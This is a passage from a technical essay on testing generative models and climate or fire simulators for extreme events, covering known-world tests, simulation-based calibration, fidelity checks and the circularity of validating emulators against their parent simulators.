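In a simulated world, a validator can have both a short record and the truth behind it. This makes two tests possible, which people often confuse. A known-world test checks whether a generative model can get the tail right from a short record. The validator trains the model on a short piece of a long simulation and compares its extremes with those in the withheld rest. Simulation-based calibration tests a fitting procedure. The validator simulates many data sets from known parameters, fits each one, and checks whether the procedure recovers the parameters with the correct uncertainty. If the model has the wrong kind of tail, a flawless fitting procedure would still pass the calibration test, but the model would fail the known-world test.

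### Thirty-six years out of a thousand

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, ran a known-world test on DeepX-GAN, a generative adversarial network. It produces 30-day sequences of maps showing each summer day's highest temperature across the Middle East and North Africa. The simulated world was a 1,000-year run of the climate model CESM2 under constant pre-industrial conditions, so the probability of a given heatwave stays the same throughout. The test had five steps:

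1. Set aside a fixed 660 years and use none of them for training.
2. Draw a random block of 36 consecutive years from the other 340, to match the length of the 1979–2014 reanalysis record used later in the study.
3. Train the network on this block and generate new sequences.
4. Compare the extremes in those sequences with the extremes in the 660 years.
5. Do this six times with different blocks.

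An ordinary network of this type can learn how hot each place gets without learning which places get hot together. DeepX-GAN therefore receives an extra measure of spatial dependence during training, which gives more weight to pairs of places whose extremes tend to coincide. For places $i$ and $j$, with temperatures $x_i$ and $x_j$ and distribution functions $F_i$ and $F_j$, the extremal correlation is

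$$\chi_{ij}=\lim_{q\to 1}P\left(F_i(x_i)>q \mid F_j(x_j)>q\right).$$

It is the chance that one place is extremely hot given that the other is. The baseline was SPATE-GAN, the network DeepX-GAN extends, which lacks this weighting.

| Feature | DeepX-GAN | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Return levels of the region's average temperature | Close to the withheld years up to several centuries | Increasingly too high beyond 120 years |
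| Size of connected hot areas | Within the range of the withheld years | Beyond that range, which ends at 19% of the region |
| Extremal correlation between places | Closer to the withheld years | Further from them |

DeepX-GAN clearly did better, but the evidence quickly becomes sparse at long return periods. In 660 years, one expects 5.5 exceedances of the true 120-year level and 2.2 of the 300-year level, with an 11% chance that the 300-year level is never exceeded. Agreement "up to several centuries" therefore depends on a handful of hot years. The six repeats add no more such years, because they all use the same 660 years as the reference.

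The comparison of hot areas is also less decisive, because exceeding the reference's range is not an error in itself. Liu and colleagues argue that areas larger than any in the 660 years are unlikely to be physically plausible, but a perfect model that generated another 660 years would exceed the reference's largest hot area half the time, and one that generated 6,600 years would do so 10 times out of 11. A very long synthetic catalogue that never exceeded it would be suspicious.

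A generalised extreme value distribution fitted to the same 36 years gave very uncertain levels at long return periods, whereas DeepX-GAN's estimates stayed close to the reference for all the blocks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network uses information from places with correlated extremes. Its estimates may also be close because its design favours a light tail, as Gu and colleagues reported for this family of models, and the average temperature of a large region happens to have one. Repeating the test in a simulated world with heavy tails, such as one of fire sizes, would help to separate the two explanations.

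An earlier test in a simulated world also suggests that a network's performance depends on the variable. *Modelling and simulating spatial extremes by combining extreme value theory* (2021) used a 2,000-year climate simulation to test a similar network for western Europe, with the tail at each location modelled using extreme value theory. Training on about 50 years of data gave reasonably good results, but the network captured the dependence between temperature extremes better than the dependence between rainfall extremes, because heat covers large areas more evenly. Fires are even patchier than rainfall, so good results for heat are weak evidence that a network could learn the joint structure of a fire season from forty years of data.

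### The chance that a new year breaks the record

After this test, Liu and colleagues trained DeepX-GAN on the ERA5 reanalysis and estimated the chance of heat beyond the 36-year record. Their benchmark requires no assumption about the tail. In a stable climate, all 37 years are equally likely to be the hottest, so the new year beats the previous 36 with probability

$$\frac{1}{36+1}\approx 2.7\%.$$

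The 2.7% benchmark is an average over all the records that the same climate could have produced. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the chance for a single record depends on whether its years were unusually hot or mild. If years are independent, the median chance is 1.9%, and 90% of records have a chance between 0.14% and 8.0%. A model could therefore match the benchmark perfectly by giving 2.7% everywhere, even though that value would be wrong in almost every place.

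The simulated world allows a sharper test of the same quantity. At each place, a validator can count how many of the 660 withheld years were hotter than the hottest of the 36 training years (about 18 on average), divide by 660, and compare the result with the model's probability for that place. This would show whether the network can recognize where the training years happened to include an unusually hot one.

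The benchmark also applies to a single place, but Liu and colleagues use it to define hotspots among blocks of nine grid cells, where a record in any cell counts. A block's expected chance of a record is 2.7% only if all nine cells always break their records together, and would be 22% if the cells were independent. A block with a 10% chance may therefore be ordinary. In the real data, warming also raises the chance above the benchmark.

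### Agreement in a short simulation

The length of the withheld simulation limits how much a known-world test can show. Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, report that their emulator of a global storm-resolving model closely matches the model's rain and wind up to the 99.9999th percentile. Values above that level are less rare than they sound, because the percentile pools values from all over the world. The grid has about 66 million cells, so about 66 cells exceed that level in an average map.

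The simulation had only ten usable years, nine of which were training data. The comparison is good evidence that the emulator reproduces the violent core of a storm, which insurers need to estimate wind damage. It cannot show how often a particular region gets storms as rare as one a century, because ten years of one simulation are too few to measure that.

The choice of summary statistic matters as much as the length of the simulation. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025) ran several generative emulators for 100 simulated years each and compared the results with PlaSim, a fast, simplified climate model. The distributions of values pooled over all grid cells matched well, including in the tails, even though the emulators were trained only to predict the next six hours. But Lancelin and colleagues' PlaSim emulator got the return periods of week-long heatwaves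 wrong.

The two results are compatible. Pooled values don't show how long heat lasts or how far it spreads, so an emulator can produce the right number of hot cells but too few hot weeks. The emulators also differ in design. The one Lancelin and colleagues used is deterministic and represents only the atmosphere, without the soil moisture that strongly affects summer heat. A validator should therefore test the summary the user needs, such as the area burned in a month, rather than the distribution of single cells.

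### Steering a climate model towards rare heatwaves

Lancelin and colleagues used their emulator to steer PlaSim itself rather than to estimate probabilities directly. Their method is called AI+RES (RES stands for rare event sampling), and the aim is to concentrate computing time on the few simulations that are heading for an extreme.

The method starts 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July, with slightly different initial conditions. Every five days, the emulator makes 100 forecasts from each simulation's current state and averages their temperatures for the week beginning 1 August. After an initial period without selection, the algorithm copies simulations with hot forecasts and stops those with cool ones, keeping the total at 400. A small disturbance to the surface pressure makes the copies drift apart.

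This selection makes heatwaves far too common among the final simulations, so the algorithm uses weights to correct for it. If it copies a simulation with score $V$ in proportion to $e^{V}$, it weights each copy in proportion to $e^{-V}$ when calculating the final probability. PlaSim computes all the weather, and the emulator only determines which simulations continue. A biased emulator therefore makes the search less efficient but does not bias the probabilities.

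Lancelin and colleagues compared this method and several alternatives with 50,000 ordinary PlaSim summers, for week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest.

| Method | Performance against the 50,000 summers |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary simulations | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| Rare event sampling steered by the current temperature | Levels off beyond about 100 years |
| Generalised Pareto fit to 400 simulations | Range includes the true levels, but is up to four times as wide as that of AI+RES at about 10,000 years |
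| AI+RES | Accurate up to 50,000 years |

The method steered by the current temperature produced return levels that flattened out, as if heatwaves had a physical upper limit. They flattened because the method had missed the weather patterns that lead from an ordinary July to an extreme August. Without the 50,000 summers for comparison, a researcher might have mistaken this error for a real limit.

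The 50,000 summers in the reference should contain about 50 events beyond the 1,000-year level, but only five beyond the 10,000-year level and one beyond the 50,000-year level, so the agreement is much better supported at 1,000 years. At a return period of 10,000 years, the method was generally more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, but for the precision of the probabilities in France, the gain peaked at a factor of 25 and then fell to 10, probably because of sampling error.

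AI+RES needs a simulator that researchers can stop, copy and restart, so it cannot replace a generative model trained on a historical record. It could, however, make tests with a known answer feasible for slower, more detailed simulators, which nobody can run for 50,000 summers. Lancelin and colleagues suggest using AI+RES's catalogues of extremes to train and validate emulators.

### Recovering a known mechanism from synthetic fires

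The same idea can test an explanation of how fires grow. ESIIL's *Method 3*, a protocol from a US environmental data-science centre, starts with synthetic fires that follow a rule the researchers choose, such as a fixed relation between a fire's perimeter and how long it has burned. They measure the synthetic fires exactly as they would real ones and run their whole analysis on them. They accept the analysis only if it recovers the relation within a set tolerance and consistently ranks the correct mechanism first.

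The protocol then degrades the data with coarser maps, fewer dates and different ways of tracing the perimeter, none of which should change the preferred mechanism. If two mechanisms produce fires that differ by less than the measurement uncertainty, the researchers report that the data cannot distinguish them. The protocol is a plan for tests and contains no results. Its last rule would suit fire sizes well, since a lognormal and a heavy Pareto tail can look almost the same over the range of 54 fires.

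A recovery test could also show why FireGen's Poisson version overestimated the number of fires. Hineman and colleagues could simulate records from a Poisson process with a known density, refit the model to them, and compare the totals. If the refitted model still produced too many fires, the error would have to come from the numerical approximation or the simulation code, because the simulated fires would satisfy the Poisson assumption by construction.

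The tolerance is hard to set because estimates vary by chance even when the procedure is correct. With $n$ fires above the threshold, the maximum likelihood estimate of the shape parameter has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$. For 40 fires and a true shape of 0.5, this is 0.24, so a correct procedure would fail a test with a tolerance of 0.1 about two times in three. A single recovery test can therefore reject correct code, and it can also pass faulty code that reports very wide uncertainty.

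### Simulation-based calibration

In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that avoids this problem by using many true parameter values instead of one. It applies to Bayesian fitting, which starts from a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Fitting uses the data to update the prior to a posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. Software usually represents the posterior by a set of random draws.

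A simple model shows why testing with one true value is not enough. Let the prior for a quantity $\mu$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a single observation $y$ equal $\mu$ plus normal noise of variance 1. The correct posterior is normal with mean $y/2$ and variance 1/2. Its 95% interval misses $\mu$ 22% of the time if the validator sets $\mu=2$, but only 0.6% of the time if $\mu=0$. The miss rate is 5% only on average over values of $\mu$ drawn from the prior. Code that mistakenly used variances ten times too large would almost never miss either value, so it would seem better than the correct code. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes recovering one true value and simulation-based calibration as two ends of a spectrum, with the second requiring many more fits.

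The full test works as follows:

1. Draw a parameter value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set $y$ using that value.
3. Fit the model to $y$ and take $L$ independent draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$ from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than $\tilde\theta$. This count is the rank of the true value, from 0 to $L$.
5. Repeat the first four steps $N$ times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

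If the procedure is correct, every rank is equally likely. The reason is that one can generate the same pairs of parameters and data in either order:

$$p(\tilde\theta)\,p(y\mid\tilde\theta)=p(y)\,p(\tilde\theta\mid y).$$

Given the data, the true value is therefore one more draw from the posterior. It is interchangeable with the other $L$ draws, so it is equally likely to land in each of the $L+1$ positions, just as a new year is equally likely to take any of 37 places.

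### An example with forty fires

Suppose a modeller is fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to 40 fires above a threshold, with a wide prior on the scale and shape. To test the software, the validator draws a scale and a shape from the prior, say a shape of 0.42, and simulates 40 fire sizes from them. The software returns 99 posterior draws. If 63 of them have a shape below 0.42, the rank of the true shape is 63. After 1,000 repetitions, the 1,000 ranks are spread over 100 possible values, an average of 10 per value.

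If the procedure is correct, the counts should vary around 10, with about 99% of them between 3 and 19. Talts and colleagues found that about 20 counts per bar balances noise and detail well, so the validator could merge neighbouring ranks into 50 bars.

| Histogram of ranks for the shape parameter | What is wrong with the posterior |
|---|---|
| U-shaped | Too narrow, so the fit is overconfident |
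| Humped in the middle | Too wide, so the fit is more uncertain than it should be |
| Sloping up to the right | Shapes too low, so the largest fires are too rare |
| Sloping down to the right | Shapes too high, so the largest fires are too common |

Large errors are obvious. If the posterior had the right centre but half the correct standard deviation, the lowest and highest ranks would each occur about 110 times instead of 10. Spikes at the two ends can also have a harmless cause. Many algorithms produce posterior draws in a chain, where each draw resembles the one before, so the draws bunch together on one side of the true value. Talts and colleagues therefore recommend keeping only draws that are far enough apart in the chain to be nearly independent.

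Smaller errors are easy to miss by eye. Suppose the fitted shapes are too low by a fifth of a posterior standard deviation, or about 0.05 with 40 fires. The highest rank would then occur about 15 times instead of 10, which is well within the normal variation. The average rank, however, would rise from 49.5 to about 55, a shift of six standard errors. This bias matters to a planner because, in the invented example near the start, lowering the shape from 0.5 to 0.45 reduces the 1,000-year fire from 1,235,000 acres to 961,000. Talts and colleagues recommend plotting the cumulative distribution of the ranks to make small deviations visible.

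Running a thousand fits takes little computation for a two-parameter distribution but a lot for a model of whole fire seasons. One solution is to train a neural network on many simulated data sets so that it can return the posterior for any new data set almost immediately. Arruda, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, note that training such a network can be worthwhile even for a few real data sets, because it makes tests that need hundreds or thousands of posteriors practical.

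### What a flat histogram can miss

A correct procedure passes, apart from random variation, but an incorrect one can pass too. The histogram combines all the simulated data sets, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A procedure might underestimate the shape when the 40 fires are small and overestimate it when they are large, and still produce a flat histogram. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) constructed an example of this kind. They had to design it carefully, and they doubt that such an error would often arise by accident.

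Software that ignores the data is a more realistic failure. If a bug makes it return draws from the prior every time, the true shape and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform and the software passes without using any information from the fires. In *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) use this case to show that calibration tests are necessary but not sufficient, and write that such a model would pass any joint calibration test.

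That goes too far, because Modrák and colleagues had already shown how to catch the error. The validator can rank any quantity computed from the parameters and the data together, and a good default is the log-likelihood of the whole data set,

$$f(\theta,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{40}\log p(y_i\mid\theta).$$

The parameters that generated the fires usually fit them better than random draws from the prior. If the software ignores the data and just returns draws from the prior, the true parameters will therefore rank near the top by fit far too often. In a test with a simple normal model, Modrák and colleagues detected this after only a handful of simulations, although the ranks of the parameters themselves stayed uniform.

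Losing a single observation is harder to detect. When the software ignored one data point out of 20, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the missing point revealed the error fairly quickly. For a fire model, the most damaging point to lose is the largest fire, which could be lost through a cap on fire size or a sorting error, for instance. It therefore makes sense to include the likelihood of the largest fire among the test quantities.

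Planners also need return levels rather than parameters, and a return level depends on both the scale and the shape. In a short record, a larger scale with a lighter tail can explain the same fires as a smaller scale with a heavier tail, so the two parameters are negatively correlated in the posterior. If the software gets the spread of each parameter right but treats them as independent, the rank histograms for both parameters stay flat. But with one exceedance a year and a shape near 0.5, the posterior is about 50% too wide for the 10-year level and about 15% too wide for the 1,000-year level. Both errors would appear as humps in rank histograms of the return levels.

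Modrák and colleagues recommend adding quantities that match the purpose of the model, such as particular predictions. For extreme events, that means return levels or the probability of a million-acre fire. They also prove that a quantity and any strictly increasing function of it give equivalent results, so rescaling a parameter adds nothing. The 1,000-year level is informative only because it combines two uncertain parameters.

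Validators have to limit how many quantities they check, because five independent checks at the 5% level raise at least one false alarm 23% of the time. But no single quantity catches every error. In another of Modrák and colleagues' examples, an exponent in a formula was off by one, which biased the estimates only slightly. Checks on one of the parameters and on the prior density detected this error much sooner than checks on the joint likelihood.

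A passed calibration test is also valid only for data like those the prior produces. Talts and colleagues tested INLA, a fast approximate method for fitting spatial models, on a simulated survey of HIV in Kenya. They found a small bias and judged the method good for a country where about 5.4% of people have the virus, but inappropriate for Australia, where 0.1% do, because the data would contain too many zeros. The Portuguese wildfire study *XGBoost meets INLA* also uses INLA, and fire data, such as the records behind WULFFSS, can be just as sparse. A calibration test for a fire model should therefore simulate data as sparse as the real data.

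### Whether the simulated world resembles the real one

Simulation-based calibration cannot detect a wrong assumption that the simulation and the fit share. Suppose real fire sizes have a heavy Pareto tail but the modeller assumes a lognormal one. The validator simulates lognormal fires, the software fits a lognormal distribution to them, and the ranks are uniform. With the two distributions compared earlier, the lognormal model would still make million-acre fires about seven times too rare.

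Predictive checks can fill part of this gap because they use the real record. Dax and colleagues point out that a failed predictive check can mean either that the fit is inaccurate or that the model cannot produce the observed data. If the software has passed a thorough calibration test, the second explanation becomes much more likely. Using the two tests together works best for common events, because a model with the wrong tail rarely fails a predictive check against a short record.

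Known-world tests also can't show whether a model represents real extremes accurately. DeepX-GAN's good results are for heat in CESM2, and Lancelin and colleagues state that their work does not address how faithfully PlaSim's rare events represent the real world. An emulator can even score well by reproducing its simulator's errors. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that versions of ACE2 trained on the physical climate model SHiELD reproduced its regional errors in the temperature tail and its excess of hot days, which would improve their score in a known-world test based on SHiELD.

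## When the simulator used as judge is itself wrong

Validators who lack a long enough record often compare a generative model with a simulator instead. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The generative model agrees with the simulator.
2. The simulator is reliable.
3. Therefore the generative model is reliable.

Let $G$, $S$ and $R$ be the yearly probabilities of a million-acre fire in the generative model, in the simulator and in reality. The error of the generative model then has an upper limit:

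$$|G-R|\le |G-S|+|S-R|$$

A comparison with the simulator measures only $|G-S|$, the gap between the model's estimate and the simulator's. If the simulator gives an event a probability of 1% and the true probability is 3%, a model that matches the simulator perfectly understates the risk threefold. A model that gives 2% fails the comparison but is closer to the truth.

The argument therefore holds only if the simulator is reliable in the tail. Developers can usually show that a simulator gets averages and common events right, but showing that it gets million-acre fires right is the same problem they hoped to solve by using the simulator.

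### Agreement that training produces anyway

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the generative model learned from the simulator in the first place. Let $A$ mean that the two agree about the tail, and $H$ that the simulator's tail is right. Bayes' rule gives the odds on $H$ after seeing the agreement:

$$\frac{P(H\mid A)}{P(\text{not }H\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

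Successful training makes the model agree with the simulator whether or not the simulator is correct, so the first ratio on the right-hand side is close to 1 and agreement barely changes the odds. If another team's model, built from different data, would agree with the simulator 60% of the time when the simulator is correct and 20% when it is wrong, agreement would raise even odds that the simulator is correct to three to one.

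Agreement with the simulator after training shows that the training worked, even if the simulator is wrong. DeepX-GAN's match with 660 withheld years of climate model output was evidence that it had learned more than its 36 training years contained. But the match is not evidence that the climate model is accurate, because it would support the same conclusion about the network if the climate model's heatwaves were all five degrees too cool.

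### Ten thousand years from one emulator

Paciorek and Cooley built their 10,560 years of weather from 12 starting dates, the ocean temperatures of 22 real years, and 40 repetitions of those years. Their fits to annual maxima overestimated the rare rainfall counted in the ensemble, especially in the wettest places. A year is too short a block because the wettest day of a quiet year is an ordinary storm. Blocks of five years or more removed the bias, as did fitting only the 499 largest days. For temperature, whose tail is bounded almost everywhere, even annual maxima worked well.

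These comparisons validate the curve fitting. The fitted curve and the count both come from the emulator ACE2, so they would match equally well if ACE2 produced half as much rain as real storms do.

That limitation matters for the bounded rainfall tails in 56% of US grid cells, which could mean either that earlier studies included too many ordinary storms or that ACE2's tail is too light. Paciorek and Cooley give some support for the first explanation by citing a study of 1,750 years from a regional climate model, in which the shape parameter also fell as the blocks grew longer. But the shape parameter can fall without becoming negative, as it must be for a bounded tail. The second explanation is possible because ACE2 smooths its weather maps, which could weaken the heaviest local rain. Running ACE2 for more years would not help decide between the explanations, because it would only give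 a more precise estimate of ACE2's own tail.

The estimated rainfall depends strongly on the shape parameter. The 499 largest days in 10,560 years correspond to a threshold exceeded about once in 21 years. The 100,000-year rainfall lies 6.9 scale units above that threshold if the shape parameter is −0.05, but 13.3 units above it if the shape is 0.1 and the scale is unchanged. Paciorek and Cooley report standard errors that are generally below 15% of the estimated rainfall, even at very long return periods, but these include only the noise from simulating a finite number of years. They also caution that the 22 years of ocean temperatures may constrain the weather. The ensemble uses each of those years 480 times, so it contains no storms that depend on ocean patterns absent from those years.

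### Errors copied from the parent and errors added

Zhang uses the term "parent" for the simulator or reanalysis that an emulator is trained on, and separates the errors the emulator copies from its parent from those it adds. Zhang varies one thing at a time. ACE2 has versions with nearly the same design but different parents, the physical model SHiELD and the reanalysis ERA5. Comparison with another physical model, CAM6, shows how similar two unrelated models can be.

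The table shows the error, relative to ERA5, in the size of rare temperature departures from normal over land. The summer column covers the 99th percentile of daily departures, and the winter column covers the 1st.

| Model | Parent | Summer hot extremes | Winter cold extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHiELD | None | +13.0% | −17.9% |
| ACE2-SHiELD | SHiELD | +9.4% | −17.0% |
| ACE2S-SHiELD+ | SHiELD | +10.4% | −21.0% |
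| ACE2-ERA5 | ERA5 | +1.5% | +3.7% |
| CAM6 | None | +2.5% | −6.6% |

The two emulators trained on SHiELD share its errors, including an excess of hot days, while the one trained on ERA5 does not. Between 2001 and 2010, SHiELD had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days as ERA5, depending on the temperature threshold. Most of the excess arises because SHiELD's average climate is too warm in hot places, so users could correct much of it without changing the emulator.

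The emulators added a different error by making warm and cool departures over land fade too quickly. Zhang measured this by correlating a day's temperature departure with the departure some days later. In summer, the correlation fell below 0.1 within 8 days in the ACE2 emulators, compared with 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5. One likely reason is that ACE2 has no variable for soil moisture, whereas in both parents evaporation from wet soil cools the air for weeks after rain. The correlation between evaporation and rain 14 to 30 days earlier was only about a fifth as strong in the ACE2 emulators as in their parents.

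NeuralGCM, an emulator that combines physical equations with machine learning, kept nearly all of ERA5's summer temperature persistence even though it also lacks soil moisture. But it lost about as much of the link between past rain and evaporation as ACE2 did, so checking temperature persistence alone would have missed the error.

This could matter more for wildfire than the temperature errors. Landscapes become flammable over weeks of drying, and Zhang argues that an emulator without soil moisture cannot represent how drought intensifies later heat. ACE2-ERA5 closely reproduces ERA5's distribution of daily temperatures but would probably be a poor source of weather for simulated fire seasons. Zhang did not test rainfall extremes, so the study does not show whether ACE2 produces them too rarely.

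### Comparing a simulator with the record

A fidelity test is a predictive check applied to a simulator instead of a fitted model. It is a standard part of UNSEEN, which estimates the risk of unprecedented events from large ensembles of simulations. *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method after record rain flooded southern England in the winter of 2013/14.

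They used past runs of the UK Met Office's climate prediction system. Each set of 40 runs began from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean, and the runs then drifted apart, giving 22,400 simulated winter months against 210 observed ones. The fidelity test had four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 series from the simulated months, each as long as the observed record.
2. Calculate the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of every series. Skewness measures asymmetry, and kurtosis measures the weight of the tails.
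3. Calculate the same four numbers for the observed record.
4. Accept the simulator if each observed number lies within the middle 95% of the simulated ones.

Southeast England passed the test, and Thompson and colleagues then estimated a 7% chance that at least one month in any given winter would have record rainfall. They put the yearly chance of a month as wet as January 2014, which had 205 millimetres of rain, at just over 1%.

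Later users also check that runs do not drift towards a different climate as they get longer, and that they have diverged enough to count as independent samples. *Potential for surprising heat and drought events in wheat-producing regions* describes these checks for a seasonal forecasting system and excludes any forecast lead time at which the median correlation between runs was above 0.25. A public notebook called *California Fires* applies the independence, stability and fidelity tests to August temperatures in California. Passing these tests supports the simulated heat but not any fires derived from it.

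The fidelity test has little power in the tail, however cleverly one chooses the statistics. Suppose a simulator is exactly right up to the 100-year level but wrong about how far rarer events go beyond it. A 35-year record contains no year above that level with probability $0.99^{35}=0.70$, and such a record is equally likely under the simulator and in reality. A test that wrongly rejects a correct simulator 5% of the time can therefore reject this faulty one at most

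$$0.05+(1-0.99^{35})\approx 35\%$$

of the time. If the simulator goes wrong only beyond the 1,000-year level, the limit is 8%.

Real statistics do worse than this limit because skewness and kurtosis vary so much in short samples. Even for a normal distribution, whose true skewness is zero, the skewness of 35 values falls between about −0.8 and 0.8 in 95% of samples. For fire sizes, with a shape parameter of 0.5, the true skewness and kurtosis do not exist, and the sample values depend mostly on the largest fire in the record. Taking logarithms of the sizes first would make the statistics more stable but less sensitive to the largest fires.

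Thompson and colleagues' estimates varied widely when they used only 35 simulated years at a time. The estimated 1-in-100 rainfall level could be as high as 234 millimetres, but in the full ensemble the chance of that much rain was 0.05%, not 1%. They also warn that results from a single climate model may be overconfident.

### Amazon floods caused by a correction

*Interpreting extreme climate impacts from large ensemble simulations* (Kelder, Wanders and colleagues, 2022) examines a case in which the statistics could not settle whether the simulated extremes were realistic. The study uses 2,000 years of Amazon river flow, simulated by feeding a climate model's output into a hydrological model. Some simulated monthly floods were far larger than any in the 30 years of observations.

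These floods were unprecedented, but that alone was not a reason to dismiss them. In 2009 the Amazon had its highest flood in 107 years of water-level records, and a higher one followed three years later. Kelder and colleagues compared the observed flow with 10,000 simulated 30-year series but could not tell from the statistics whether the largest floods were realistic. For example, several flood peaks might have coincided in a way that the short record happened not to contain.

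They traced the largest floods back through the models and found that the cause was the bias correction, an adjustment meant to bring the climate model's rainfall closer to observations before it entered the hydrological model. The correction produced unrealistic rainfall, and the hydrological model turned it into unprecedented floods. Bias corrections are common because many simulators have errors in their averages. But an adjustment that improves ordinary months can distort the extreme ones, where there are few or no observations to guide it.

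### A wildfire ensemble of 1,440 years

Ribeiro, Billing and colleagues applied the large-ensemble approach to fire in *Ensemble-based global fire modeling as a tool to characterize extreme wildfire events* (2026). They used LPJmL-SPITFIRE, a simulator of vegetation and fire in which burning removes fuel and regrowth restores it. They ran it on 40 versions of the weather from 1979 to 2014, all from one climate model, for a total of 1,440 simulated years. They compared these with two 36-year runs, one using a single ensemble member and the other using a reanalysis.

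The ensemble's largest values were usually much higher than those in the reanalysis run. In temperate North America, the reanalysis run's largest departure from the trend in yearly carbon emissions from fire was 80% below the ensemble's largest. The ensemble also showed that the worst fire years need not have the most dangerous fire weather, because fuel and ignitions matter too.

The largest of 1,440 values will nearly always exceed the largest of 36, so higher maxima are not evidence that the simulator is right. For the run that used a member of the ensemble, the result is true by construction, because that run's maximum cannot exceed the ensemble's.

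The exceptions are more informative. In boreal North America, Central America and northern Africa, the reanalysis run had a larger maximum for burned area or emissions than the whole ensemble. If both came from the same distribution, this would happen with probability

$$\frac{36}{36+1{,}440}\approx 2.4\%$$

for each variable in each region, or in about a third of a region out of 14. Three regions is more than one would expect, even allowing for two closely related variables. The ensemble may therefore miss some combinations of weather and fuel that the real climate produced. Ribeiro and colleagues call the exceptions modest and suggest that fixed lightning may play a part, since every member of the ensemble uses the same lightning data.

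Other simplifications probably affect the tail too. SPITFIRE does not explicitly simulate fire spreading through treetops, which is characteristic of the most extreme fires in boreal forests. The bias correction also keeps each weather variable within the range found in the reanalysis, so new extremes can come only from new combinations and sequences of weather. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the burned area and emissions with satellite estimates for 2002 to 2014 and found that the year-to-year variation in global totals agreed well. But thirteen years of data are too few to test a 1,440-year maximum, and they acknowledge that the simulator's performance on extreme fires remains less explored.

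### Trained on simulated fires, tested on real ones

Testing on real fires avoids the circularity. The network scored against FARSITE's simulated fires was never tested this way. In *Generative Algorithms for Fusion of Physics-Based Wildfire Spread Models with Satellite Data*, however, Shaddy, Ray and colleagues (2023) trained a network on simulations from WRF-SFIRE and then tested it on four real Californian fires. WRF-SFIRE couples weather and fire, so heat from the flames changes the wind that drives them.

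The network reconstructs how a fire spread during its first two days from scattered satellite detections. Its training data came from 20 simulated fires on flat ground covered uniformly in brush. Shaddy and colleagues rotated and shifted these to make 10,000 examples, then degraded each one to look like satellite data. For the real fires, they compared the reconstructed outlines with infrared maps made from aircraft, using the Sørensen score:

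$$\frac{2A}{2A+B+C}$$

Here $A$ is the area that burned in both the reconstruction and reality, $B$ is the burned area that the network missed, and $C$ is the area that it wrongly marked as burned. A perfect score is 1. The network averaged 0.81 over the four fires, compared with 0.78 for an earlier method that used no simulator. On the three fires with an official ignition time, the network's estimate was off by 32 minutes on average.

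Shaddy and colleagues selected only fires that fitted inside the area covered by the training data, a square about 31 kilometres wide. The rule is reasonable for a network with a fixed map size, but it excludes fires that outgrow that square in two days, which someone validating a model of extreme events would want to include.

A later version by Shaddy, Binder and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Algorithms for Wildfire Progression Reconstruction from Multi-Modal Satellite Active Fire Measurements*, used 140 more realistic training simulations of fires that burned in the United States in 2023, with real terrain, fuel and weather. It also took ignition times from a second type of satellite. But the square shrank to 12.8 kilometres on a side, or about 40,000 acres, which made the selection rule stricter.

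The average score over five fires was again 0.81. On the three fires that both versions reconstructed, the average was 0.81 for the older network and 0.79 for the newer one. The satellite inputs also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the simulator. Still, it suggests the score depends little on how realistic the simulator is, because the satellite detections already outline most of the fire. Replacing the real terrain with flat ground changed the fire's estimated arrival time by less than half an hour in 97% of burned pixels.

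The simulator matters more where detections are missing. For the Tennant fire, the satellites provided almost no detections for about 20 hours, and the newer network missed 43% of the burned area and scored only 0.67. The version published in 2026 under the same title also reports that terrain contributed more when the satellite data were uninformative. A generative model of future fires has no detections at all, so good reconstructions are weak evidence that WRF-SFIRE would give such a model the right extremes.

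### Ways out of the circle

Real events of moderate size can expose a simulator's errors before anyone relies on it for larger ones. Carlson's test of FSim found that its match to real fires worsened as fire size increased, which is a reason not to extrapolate to still larger fires. Weather models can be tested this way much more often, because they can run as forecasts. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) used machine-learned models to generate 7,424 forecasts from each day of summer 2023. It focused on forecasts ten days ahead, which have had time to diverge but still depend on the starting weather, so each can be compared with what happened. A simulation that has run freely for years can be compared with real weather only through overall statistics.

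In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) report that 5.8% of observed temperatures fell outside the range of a 50-member physics-based ensemble, but only 0.6% fell outside the range of the 7,424-member machine learning ensemble. They treat this coverage as grounds for using the larger ensemble as a reference for worst-case heat. But a larger ensemble covers more outcomes even if its model is no better. An observation should fall outside the range of $n$ perfect forecasts with probability $2/(n+1)$, which is 3.9% for 50 members and 0.03% for 7,424. Observations therefore fell outside the machine learning ensemble's range about twenty times as often as they should have, compared with about 1.5 times for the physics-based ensemble.

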